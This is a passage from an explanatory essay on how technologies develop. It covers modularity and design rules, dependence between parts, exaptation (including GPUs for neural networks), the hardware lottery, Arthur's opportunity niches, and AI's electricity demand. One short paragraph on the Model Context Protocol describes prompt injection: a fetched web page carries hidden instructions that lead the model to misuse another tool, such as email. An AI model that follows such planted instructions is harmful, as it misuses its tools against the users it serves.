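For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million. For Hora, n is 10 and the answer is 10.6, but he needs 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which makes about 1,170. Simon estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long, but the ratio of these totals is about 2,000. Simon counted only the five or so parts that Hora loses in an interruption, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten.

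The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds | Parts Hora adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |

Without interruptions, Hora is slightly slower because joining subassemblies is extra work. The parable also assumes that stable subassemblies exist and that Hora already knows which parts belong together. Simon, who didn't take the numbers seriously, wanted to show that complex organisms can evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms on the way. Similarly, Arthur and Polak's program needed the full adder to reach longer adders.

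But both watchmakers are assembling a watch that someone has already designed. An inventor also needs to know whether a change to one subassembly will force changes to the others.

### Design rules and the value of a failed trial

IBM had this problem around 1960. Its computers used different sets of instructions, so customers who bought a faster machine often had to rewrite their programs. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then at Harvard Business School, made IBM's solution the main case in their book *Design Rules*. They wrote that supporting older systems had become "a problem of nightmarish proportions" (quoted in Harvard Gazette, *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000). IBM sent a group of engineers to a Connecticut motel and told them not to come out until they had solved it, according to The Innovation Show, a podcast that interviewed Baldwin and Clark.

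They came back with a set of design rules. Every computer in a new family, the System/360, would accept the same instructions and connect to other equipment in the same way. As long as engineers followed these rules, they could change the inside of a processor or a disk drive without consulting anyone. Baldwin calls this the first deliberate use of a modular platform strategy. IBM had been building computers from modular hardware, in the form of standard circuit cards, since the late 1950s, but these rules covered a whole family of machines, including ones nobody had designed yet. Other companies were soon selling disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM's computers.

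Baldwin and Clark compare each attempt to improve a module to a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something but no obligation to do so. A company can adopt a new disk drive if it turns out better than the old one and drop it otherwise. Suppose that a complete redesign of a computer is as likely to reduce its value as to raise it, and that the change in value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. A company that keeps the redesign only if it is an improvement gains 0.4σ on average. If the same uncertainty is spread evenly over N independent modules, each has a standard deviation of σ/√N, and the company can decide on each one separately:

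average gain = N × 0.4 × σ/√N = 0.4σ√N

If σ is $10 million, one complete redesign is worth $4 million on average, and separate redesigns of 25 modules are worth $20 million. The company gains more because it can keep the good changes without accepting the bad ones. If ten teams work on each module and the company keeps the best result, the average gain rises to about $77 million, before subtracting the cost of the 250 trials.

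Some modules are worth many trials and others very few. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, relate a module's option value to how much trial results vary, what a trial costs, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. Changing a highly visible module is expensive because other modules have to change with it. A company should also subtract the cost of creating the modular design. This cost can be large because engineers have to understand how the parts affect one another before they can write good rules.

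### Why dependence between parts slows improvement

Baldwin and Clark's calculation assumes that the modules are independent. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out what happens when they are not. In their model, a technology has n components, each with its own cost, and a change to any component affects d components, including itself. An attempt at improvement has three steps:

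1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component that it affects.
3. Keep the new costs only if their total is lower than before.

After many attempts t, the total cost falls as

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Components affected by each change (d) | Cost after each doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
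|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the previous cost | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many |

Components that have to change together are harder to improve because several random draws must go well at once. Suppose each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and a component's cost is already down to 0.1. If the component can change on its own, one new draw in ten will beat that cost on average. If three such components have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens only about once in 220 attempts.

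The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with thousands of parts can eventually improve as fast as one with ten, provided that each change affects the same small number of parts in both. In real designs, though, some components are harder to improve than others, and the hardest one eventually limits how fast the whole design improves. In one simulated design, the hardest component to improve could change only together with three others. It came to account for most of the total cost, which then fell in rare, large drops. Progress was steadier when several components were equally hard to improve.

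McNerney and colleagues point out that the costs of many products fall by about 20 per cent with each doubling of production, which is roughly what the model gives when γd is 3. This is weak support, because γ is very hard to measure independently, so almost any rate would fit. In the model, designers also try changes at random and never alter which parts depend on which. Real engineers learn from earlier attempts and often improve a design by removing a dependence.

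They can't always remove one, though. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) discusses the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can waste a little of it to keep one part from disturbing the next. In a machine like a jet engine, the parts have to be closely matched to pass power on efficiently, and side effects such as heat grow with the power. Weight limits also push designers to make one part do several jobs. This helps explain why digital electronics is easy to recombine, and why a simulation made of logic circuits is a favourable case for Arthur's account.

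Basnet and Magee tested the model's prediction on 27 technologies that had improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. They took about 100 highly cited patents for each and counted words that often signal trouble between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents had fewer such words tended to improve faster, as the model predicted. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in rates. But the measure is crude. MRI and CT scanners had some of the lowest counts even though the machines are intricate, so the words may partly reflect how people in each field write patents.

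### What modules cost

A modular product often performs worse at first than one whose parts were designed for each other. In the 1980s Sun Microsystems built workstations from standard processors, and for years they were slower than the customized machines of its rival Apollo Computer. But Apollo found it hard to keep up its pace of innovation, and Sun eventually overtook it.

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for the same trade-off in US patents. They used how readily inventors had combined components in the past to estimate how strongly those components depend on each other. Patents with moderately interdependent components received the most citations from later patents. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains why. Independent parts are easy to combine but usually yield small improvements that competitors can copy. Tightly connected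 parts allow bigger gains, but most attempts to combine them fail.

The inkjet printer was hard to develop because the ink's chemistry, the layout of the heating elements and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected each other. IBM, Xerox and others spent millions of dollars on unreliable machines. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied how bubbles form in superheated liquids and learned which combinations were worth trying. Like standard interfaces, theory can therefore reduce the number of failed trials. A design can improve slowly on average and still lead to a few very important patents, so Fleming and Sorenson's result is consistent with McNerney and colleagues' model.

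Companies that organize their work around modules can also miss changes in how the modules fit together. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer. Kasper Instruments was an early leader. When Canon brought out a better aligner, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Many of the parts were similar, but Canon had changed how they worked together. Henderson and Clark argue that established firms find such changes hard to see because their departments and habits follow the old arrangement.

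Design rules can also outlive the conditions they were made for. System/360 programs used 24-bit memory addresses, which can refer to only 2²⁴ bytes, or 16 megabytes. That was ample in 1964 but too little by the early 1980s. IBM then moved to 31 bits instead of 32, because existing programs used the remaining bit for something else. Arthur had studied this kind of lock-in before he wrote about combination. Once most people use a standard, each newcomer has a reason to choose it too, even if a better one exists. Parts of a program can persist in a similar way. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, found that the components with the most connections to others were the most likely to survive from one version of a program to the next, although they were also harder to maintain.

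A design can have too many modules or too few. In the simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, designs divided too finely became unstable because changes in one module kept disrupting the others. With too few modules, designers searched too little and settled early on inferior designs.

### Shared models and tools in AI

AI developers rely on standard interfaces. Libraries such as PyTorch supply the standard parts of neural networks and handle the details of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. Another library, Transformers, loads many models with the same few commands, so a developer can often swap one model for another by changing the model's name in the code.

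Developers also build on complete models, which many share on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from which among 1.86 million on the site. A developer can fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights. A developer can also quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

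One family tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants: 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own. Other families go much deeper, to nearly 40 generations.

These numbers measure reuse, and a derived model isn't necessarily better than its parent. A quantized copy is usually no more capable than the original, and a fine-tuned model may improve at one task and get worse at others. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions, such as licences and languages, but did not test how well the models worked. Fine-tuned models typically listed fewer languages than their parents, and derived models had documentation about half as long. The trees include only the links that developers recorded, so they miss some relationships.

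Download counts give some idea of which derived models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts fine-tuned models at 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads, models with continued pretraining at 16 per cent and quantized models at 4 per cent. But download counts are weak evidence of novelty. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a filter that detects explicit images.

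Most of these models have a single parent, so the trees look more like Darwin's gradual descent than like Arthur's combinations. Merging is closer to combination, because it makes one model out of two or more. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other derivations and left them out of their main analysis. A simple method starts from two fine-tuned versions, A and B, of the same base model, and adds both sets of changes to the base:

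merged weight = base + (A − base) + (B − base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a version trained on mathematics and 0.47 in one trained on French, adding both changes to the base gives a merged weight of 0.55. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that even plain averaging of several fine-tuned versions often beats the best single one. The common base is a kind of interface, because it ensures that a given weight has a similar role in both versions. Two models trained separately usually can't be merged this way, even if they have the same design. The weights are not modules, though, because both kinds of training change the same numbers, and when many changes conflict, the merged model can lose some of both skills.

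Interfaces between models and other software are closer to IBM's design rules. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools such as databases and calendars, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Each tool provides a description of what it does and what input it needs. The application passes this description to the model, which can then call the tool and receive the result. Connecting ten applications to 50 tools would take 500 connectors if developers built one for each pair, but with a shared protocol they need only 60, one for each application and each tool.

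The protocol fixes the format of the messages but not how the model interprets them. A tool that fetches web pages can return text with hidden instructions, and the model may follow them and misuse another tool, such as email. Replacing one tool with another that follows the same protocol can therefore still change how the whole system behaves.

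## Graphics processors and other components put to unplanned uses

Some of a component's most important uses are ones its designers never planned. De Forest meant his triode to detect radio signals, but engineers later used it in amplifiers and computers. Such a change of use is called an exaptation, a term from evolutionary biology.

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the title word for a feature that helps an organism now but that natural selection didn't build for its present role. Their examples include feathers. In one common scenario, which they use without vouching for it, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped these animals catch insects, and later made flight possible. Natural selection modified the feathers and skeleton along the way, so exaptation and ordinary adaptation alternated.

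*The Economic Implications of Exaptation* (Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2002) applied the idea to technology. It distinguishes exaptation from Schumpeter's combinations because exaptation joins a technology to a new area of use instead of to another technology. One of its cases is the phonograph, which Thomas Edison invented in 1877 and sold to offices as a dictating machine. Other people turned it into the jukebox. The paper stresses that the jukebox was missing from a list of ten possible uses that Edison published in 1878, but reproducing music was fourth on that list, so Edison had thought of the use and misjudged its value. The jukebox also added a coin mechanism to the phonograph, so exaptation and combination are less distinct than the paper suggests.

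### Counting new uses of drugs

Famous cases can't show how common exaptation is, since people rarely tell stories about components that kept their original use. Drugs have a better record, because the US Food and Drug Administration approves each one for particular uses, and doctors may then prescribe it for others. *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, by Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, used a medical database to list the new uses that had emerged by 2013 for 83 drugs approved between 1998 and 2000.

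The first method measured how far apart a drug's original and later uses were in a standard classification of diseases. A later use counted as an exaptation if it fell in a different class or subclass, unless researchers had published it before the drug reached the market. Two coders then judged every case again by how the drug worked and what it treated. They were stricter, and agreed with only 162 of the 224 exaptations that the first method had found.

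The coders judged 179 of the 430 later uses, or 42 per cent, to be exaptations. Including the drugs' 151 original uses in the total lowers the share to 31 per cent. About one exaptation in ten was radical, meaning that it gave patients a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that doctors had treated poorly or not at all. Nearly all the radical later uses were exaptations.

More than half of the drugs had no exaptations, while one had 45. The most extreme case was thalidomide, which a German company sold as a sedative in the 1950s and withdrew after it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it as a sedative to a patient with a painful complication of leprosy, and the complication cleared up. Researchers have since found at least seven biological pathways behind the drug's newer uses. In Arthur's terms, the same component uses several phenomena.

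Andriani and colleagues judged later uses by how different they were from the original use, because intentions are hard to measure. Their count would therefore include a use that a company found by deliberately testing its drug on a distant disease after launch. The share of later uses that nobody planned could be well below 42 per cent.

### Why a chip for drawing games suits neural networks

A game scene is made of many thousands of triangles. To draw each frame, a graphics processor calculates where every corner has moved and what colour every pixel should be. It repeats the same short calculation for each corner or pixel, and it can do many at once because most of the results don't depend on one another.

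A neural network needs much the same arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the products. With two units and two examples, the calculation is a small matrix multiplication:

```
| 2  1 |   | 4  1 |   | 13  4 |
| 1  3 | × | 5  2 | = | 19  7 |
```

The 13 comes from the first row of the first matrix and the first column of the second: 2 × 4 + 1 × 5. In a game, that column could be the point (4, 5), which the first matrix moves to (13, 19). In a neural network, the column holds the inputs of one example, and each row of the first matrix holds the weights of one unit. The chip can calculate all four answers at the same time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications for each example, so doing them in parallel saves a lot of time.

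### From shaders to CUDA

Early graphics chips offered a fixed set of drawing operations. From about 2001, manufacturers let game developers write short programs called shaders, which gave them more control over lighting and surfaces. Researchers soon realized that a program for calculating colours could do other calculations if they set up the problem as an image to be drawn.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics chip to run a neural network that found text in images. They stored the network's weights and inputs as two textures, the images that a game wraps around objects, and had the chip draw a rectangle over the whole screen. For each pixel, a shader multiplied a row of one texture by a column of the other and stored the result as the pixel's colour. The network ran about 20 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, even though creating the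 textures took nearly 90 per cent of the graphics chip's time.

Oh and Jung only ran a network they had already trained. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained one on graphics cards to recognize handwritten digits, using about twenty different shaders. Shaders working on neighbouring pixels couldn't exchange results, so adding up a row of products took several rounds of drawing. One of their two cards also rounded numbers to 24 bits, which was precise enough for drawing games. But training changes the weights by tiny amounts, and the rounding lost so many of these changes that the network made about twice as many errors.

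Ian Buck, one of the three, had already worked on an easier method at Stanford. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes an extension of the programming language C that let programmers describe a calculation on many numbers without mentioning triangles or textures. Brook translated the calculation into graphics commands. The test programs ran up to seven times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Buck moved to Nvidia, which in 2007 released CUDA, which let programmers use the chip directly for general calculations. Nvidia also changed the hardware so that parallel calculations could share results. Garland, Le Grand and colleagues (2008), including co-authors from a medical imaging company and an oil company, surveyed CUDA's first year of use in varied fields.

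Neural network researchers were among those who adopted CUDA. Jang, Park and Jung moved the text detector to it in *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008). In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng cut the training time of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. A year later Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained a network that misread 0.35 per cent of handwritten test digits, a record at the time.

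| Trial | Work done on the graphics chip | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Running a text detector | About 20 times |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Training on handwritten digits | Up to 3.3 times |
| Jang and colleagues, 2008 | Running a text detector | About 15 times |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Training very large networks | Up to 70 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Training on handwritten digits | About 40 times |

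Each team compared its chip with a different processor and program, so these figures don't show steady progress. Steinkraus and colleagues' figure of 3.3, for example, falls to 1.5 against a well-optimized program on the same ordinary processor.

After a network trained on two gaming cards won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, chip makers had a strong reason to design for neural networks. Google began using its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 2015. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation. Designers found that networks work well even when most calculations use low precision, so newer chips often use 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, because of the rounding problem that spoiled the 2005 trial.

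### Which part was unplanned

People often describe the graphics processor as a games chip that happened to suit AI. That is true of only part of the story:

| Stage | Makers' main purpose | Place of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable shaders, from about 2001 | Better-looking games | An unplanned use |
| CUDA, from 2007 | General computing | One possible use among many |
| TPUs and tensor cores, from 2015 | Neural networks | The planned use |

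Only the first stage is a clear exaptation. By 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues could already see that manufacturers had a strong incentive to make their chips more general, and Nvidia had hired Buck. CUDA was therefore a deliberate response to what researchers had been doing with shaders. Calling neural networks an exaptation of CUDA would stretch the term, even though Nvidia didn't design it specifically for them. CUDA is a general-purpose tool, so a new use for it isn't a departure from its intended purpose. If it were, every new program would be an exaptation of the computer.

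The component was first put to an unplanned use and then changed to suit it, much as Gould and Vrba described for feathers. But here engineers could see the new use and design for it.

### The hardware lottery

Steinkraus and colleagues considered several machine learning methods to run on their graphics cards. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees and others because these fetched data from memory too often. They chose neural networks because the arithmetic suited the chip, although many researchers then preferred support vector machines.

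Sara Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, called this kind of selection the hardware lottery. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades, until graphics processors made them winners. Hooker warned that specialized chips would make it more expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. One of her examples was capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images that ran poorly on existing chips.

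In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) tested how well AI software moves between types of processor. They sampled more than 60 functions from each of three popular AI software libraries and ran them on an Nvidia graphics processor and a Google TPU. Among the PyTorch functions, 8 per cent failed partly or completely on the graphics processor and 44 per cent on the TPU. For JAX, a library that Google designed with TPUs in mind, the TPU figure was only 3 per cent. The barrier to moving between processors therefore lay largely in the software, which developers can improve. The test did not measure whether better ideas lost out as a result.

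That harder question depends on what "better" means. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a rival to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and attributes the Transformer's success to how well it fits graphics processors. On this view, fast chips make it easy to overlook how many examples a Transformer needs. But running cheaply on machines that people can buy is also a merit. To show that the Transformer won by luck, someone would have to compare it with designs that had received similar investment in chips and software, and no such comparison exists.

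Another reply is that hardware and research influence each other. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can create a market for chips that aren't yet common by writing software for them. Tensor cores fit this argument, since Nvidia added them after neural networks had succeeded, but they also fit Hooker's, because each redesign favours methods that have already succeeded.

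Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), two Google DeepMind engineers, think it is too risky to concentrate on one kind of chip, built for matrix multiplication, because the next important method may not rely on that operation. In *All in on MatMul?*, a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, they acknowledge that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to win, and that the gains add up if everyone improves the same kind of machine. They recommend making specialized chips more programmable, as Nvidia did with its graphics processors.

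AI companies can now choose from more chip makers, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, Amazon has its own training chip, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. But this does little to help methods like capsule networks, because nearly all these chips are built around matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps, as an example of an approach that could suffer if chip makers design only for Transformers.

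### What can't be listed in advance

Dew and colleagues argue that a component has no finite list of possible uses, because its effects depend on settings that nobody has tried yet. Kauffman makes a similar claim about technology as a whole. The drug study and the history of graphics chips support the weaker claim that people often fail to list important uses. People could have predicted some of these uses with more effort, and Edison did predict one.

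Even the weaker claim implies a limit on forecasting. Someone in 1999 who estimated future demand for graphics chips by counting game players would have missed what became the chips' largest market. Forecasters can extend a trend in a component's price or speed, but they have no trend to extend for a use that nobody has thought of.

Central planners face the same difficulty. Before graphics cards became programmable, engineers built special hardware for machine learning, and one member of Steinkraus's team had seen or worked on several such projects. The machines were typically expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. Meanwhile, people who wanted better-looking games were paying for the chips that would replace these machines. A government planning AI research in the 1990s would have had little reason to spend its budget on game graphics.

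But planners can prepare for uses they can't predict. Nvidia didn't need to foresee modern AI to decide that a more programmable chip would find customers. It still had to write the software, change the hardware and support early users, often for years before sales justified the work. *Exaptation and niche construction* similarly argues that a new use doesn't create a market by itself, so entrepreneurs have to build one.

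## How technologies create demand for further technologies

An inventor can have every component for a new device and still have no reason to build it. In their simulation, Arthur and Polak supplied the reasons by writing a list of needs. Arthur uses the term "opportunity niche" for a need that some technology could profitably meet. He argues that in a real economy, most niches come from other technologies rather than directly from people's wants. People have always wanted food, shelter and company, for example, but the need for traffic lights arose only once there was traffic.

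In Arthur's account, a technology creates opportunities for further technologies in three ways. First, it needs supporting technologies to make, run and repair it. Second, it causes problems that need remedies. In the seventeenth century, for example, European miners dug deeper and their shafts flooded, and the need to drain them led to the first steam pumps. Third, once a technology exists, other people can try to do the same job better or more cheaply.

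### The car and what followed from it

The first motorists bought petrol in cans from chemists and general stores. As sales grew, shopkeepers installed pumps and oil companies built filling stations. Refiners found it harder to meet demand, because distilling crude oil only separated out the petrol already in it, often less than a fifth of the oil. In 1913 Standard Oil of Indiana began using heat and pressure to break heavier oils into lighter ones, which roughly doubled the petrol from each barrel.

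Cars raised dust and broke up roads made for horses, so road builders turned to asphalt and concrete. Drivers at busy junctions needed a way to decide who went first. In 1914, Cleveland installed an electric signal that a policeman operated from a booth. Later signals ran on timers, and still later ones used detectors under the road to sense waiting cars.

Other people worked on the car itself. In 1912 Cadillac replaced the hand crank, which could break a driver's arm, with an electric starter. Ford's moving assembly line cut the time to put together a chassis from about 12.5 hours to about 1.5 hours.

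Exhaust fumes led to the longest chain of problems and remedies. In 1970 the US Congress required car makers to cut the main pollutants by about 90 per cent, and most fitted catalytic converters from 1975. Lead ruins the catalyst, but refiners had been adding it to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. They therefore had to supply unleaded petrol and prevent knocking by other means.

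Later converters dealt with three pollutants at once, partly through this reaction between carbon monoxide and nitric oxide:

2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂

Three-way catalytic converters work well only if the engine burns about 14.7 kilograms of air with each kilogram of petrol. Too much air lets nitrogen oxides through, and too little lets through carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. Ordinary carburettors couldn't hold the ratio closely enough, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer that kept adjusting the fuel. They could then also use the computer to time the ignition and diagnose faults.

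### Arthur's cycle

Arthur arranges such events into a cycle of six steps and illustrates it with the railway locomotive. The car fits the same steps:

| Step | Railway locomotive | Car |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology enters | Engineers combine a steam engine, boiler, cranks and iron wheels | Engineers combine a petrol engine with carriage and bicycle parts |
| It replaces older ones | Horse-drawn trains | Carriages and carts |
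| It opens niches | Iron rails, railway organization | Fuel supply, traffic signals, emissions treatment |
| Old niches close | Canals and horse haulage decline | Demand for stables and horseshoes falls |
| It becomes a component | Part of systems for moving goods | Part of taxi, delivery and ambulance services |
| Prices and demand change | New costs and incentives across the economy | Land outside cities becomes more valuable |

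The steps can overlap, since people start looking for fuel and spare parts almost as soon as the first cars are on sale. New technologies can also close old niches. The economist Jacob Schmookler found that US inventors patented more and more improvements to the horseshoe for most of the nineteenth century, then lost interest as engines replaced horses.

Arthur says the cycle can go on forever because each event may trigger others. Whether it does depends on how many further technologies each new one leads to. Suppose the average is r. One invention then leads to r others, these lead to r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the expected total, including the first invention, is

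1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose each technology creates demand for an average of r further technologies. If r is 0.8, the chain dies out after an average of five technologies, including the first, but it can grow without limit if r is above 1. Arthur doesn't estimate r, and we can't estimate it from the history of the car, because historians write about technologies that led to many others.

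### Demand and technical opportunity

Economists had argued about the role of demand long before Arthur's book. In the 1960s Schmookler challenged the common view that invention mainly follows advances in knowledge. He argued that the ability to invent is widespread and that inventors go where the market is large, both because a bigger market pays more and because more people there run into problems worth solving. He counted patents for machines in up to 23 US industries, assigning each patent to the industry that would use the machine. An industry with twice the investment had about twice as many patents, and investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation.

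Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test on a much broader set of 245 manufacturing industries. Four students read 15,112 patents granted to 443 large US corporations in 1976 and 1977, and recorded where each invention came from and who was likely to use it.

| Patents counted by | Compared with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Industry that would use the machine or process | Its investment | 54% |
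| Industry that would use the material | Its purchases of materials | 15% |
| Industry that made the invention | Its sales | 24% |
| Industry that made the invention | Its sales and its type of technology | 81% |

Demand still mattered, but less than Schmookler had found. Among industries with at least one such patent, twice the investment went with about 60 per cent more patents for machines and processes. The last two rows show the effect of technical opportunity. Before he looked at their patents, Scherer sorted industries into seven groups by how rich he judged their technical knowledge to be. An extra $1 billion of sales went with about 95 more patents in electronics, but about 12 more in a comparison group of mostly mechanical industries.

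It is less certain whether demand led to the inventions or the reverse. If demand comes first, patents should follow investment with a delay, but Scherer found that patents most closely matched investment in 1974, about when the inventors were at work. He suggests that companies may have anticipated the demand, or that the result was due to chance. A promising new machine could also have persuaded companies to invest.

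Scherer's data also offer a rough check on Arthur's claim about where niches come from, although Scherer wasn't testing it. Only about 7 per cent of the patents had purely consumer uses. About 59 per cent were for use in one to three identifiable industries, and the rest had uses too broad to assign. So most of these inventions helped companies make or do something else. But companies buy machines because they expect somebody to buy what the machines produce. A catalytic converter meets a need that the car created, and the car meets people's wish to travel. Arthur's claim holds for the immediate source of a need, but the money still comes from the people or governments who buy the final product.

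By the late 1970s, many studies of individual innovations had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation. *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, published by Mowery and Rosenberg in 1979, severely criticized these studies. According to AcaWiki's summary, it objected that they defined demand too broadly, left out basic research and often confused the spread of an invention with the invention itself. The studies also tended to select successful innovations, and a researcher who looks only at successes will find a need behind nearly every one. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand is necessary but not sufficient for innovation. Nathan Rosenberg had argued earlier, for example, that people always wanted cures for infectious diseases, but doctors could do little until they knew about bacteria.

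Rosenberg had also explained, in 1969, why technical problems in existing machines guide inventors better than general demand does. A bottleneck gives engineers a specific problem to work on, which a wish for cheaper goods doesn't. Around 1900 engineers developed a steel for cutting tools that stayed hard at high temperatures, so it could cut metal several times faster than before. Existing lathes weren't strong enough to cut at those speeds. Their makers knew exactly which parts were failing, and they redesigned the gears, drives and frames. Arthur's niches work the same way when technologies create them, because they are specific technical problems. Such a problem can still be unsolvable with the parts and effects available at the time.

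### Needs without buyers

A technical need becomes effective demand only when someone can and will pay to meet it. The drug eflornithine cures a form of sleeping sickness, which is usually fatal without treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for this use in 1990, but most patients were poor people in rural Africa, and the manufacturer stopped making it within a few years. Around 2000, another company found paying customers for the same substance in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. In 2001, after a campaign by doctors and aid organizations, the original drug's owner agreed to donate supplies for sleeping sickness.

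Exhaust fumes were a similar case before 1970. Few drivers had a reason to buy a catalytic converter, because they would have paid the whole cost and received only a tiny share of the benefit from cleaner air. The law created a market for catalytic converters. Schrepel (2024), in *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions*, argues more generally that institutions and technology shape each other.

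Laws can also close a niche. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of sonic booms. This shut Concorde out of fast flights between American cities three years before it entered service. The ban explains only part of Concorde's failure, since high fuel costs would have limited its sales anyway. The ban also gave engineers a reason to work on quieter designs, such as NASA's experimental X-59. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to repeal it.

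Public dislike of a technology can have the same effect as a ban. Irradiation kills harmful bacteria in meat, and US regulators allow it, but few shops sell irradiated meat because they expect customers to avoid it.

It is harder to show that a niche stayed empty because nobody tried to fill it. Scherer found that car assembly, car parts and steel all invested heavily but attracted far fewer inventions than their spending would predict. For steel, he blamed the industry's unimaginative research and the decline of its equipment suppliers. For cars, he suggested that plants may rely on general-purpose machine tools, which his count left out.

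A technology can appear before it has a clear practical use, so Arthur's claim in his book that nothing new would appear in technology without unmet needs is too strong if taken literally. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Starkweather's laser printer followed about a decade later. The laser did meet some need, since physicists wanted a source of laser light for research, but if curiosity is a need, almost any invention would count as meeting one.

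### AI's demand for power and equipment

AI companies now create enough demand for electricity to affect national power grids. In 2025 the world's data centres used 17 per cent more electricity than the year before, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The electricity needed for each AI task is falling fast, but more people are using AI, and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use more electricity than simple questions do. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to over $700 billion.

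In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is growth of almost 16 per cent a year, slightly slower than in 2025.

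Companies have proposed far more than this. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* mentions 140 proposed schemes in the United Kingdom that could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Running constantly at that level, they would use

50 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 438 terawatt-hours a year

which is about nine-tenths of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Developers are unlikely to build all of these schemes, so a list of proposals is a poor measure of effective demand. The IEA itself says that growth will depend on financing and on the returns that investors expect from AI. An AI company may need a new power station, but it can pay for one only as long as customers or investors supply the money.

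Much of this demand is also for more of what already exists. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, citing the November outlook, that natural gas will supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for US data centres in 2030, and coal nearly half of that for AI data centres in China. The resulting emissions are another problem to solve. The IEA also warns of strain on power grids and on the supply of equipment. A shortage of transformers may lead someone to invent a better one, but manufacturers can also build more factories, so spending on power is a poor measure of the pace of invention.

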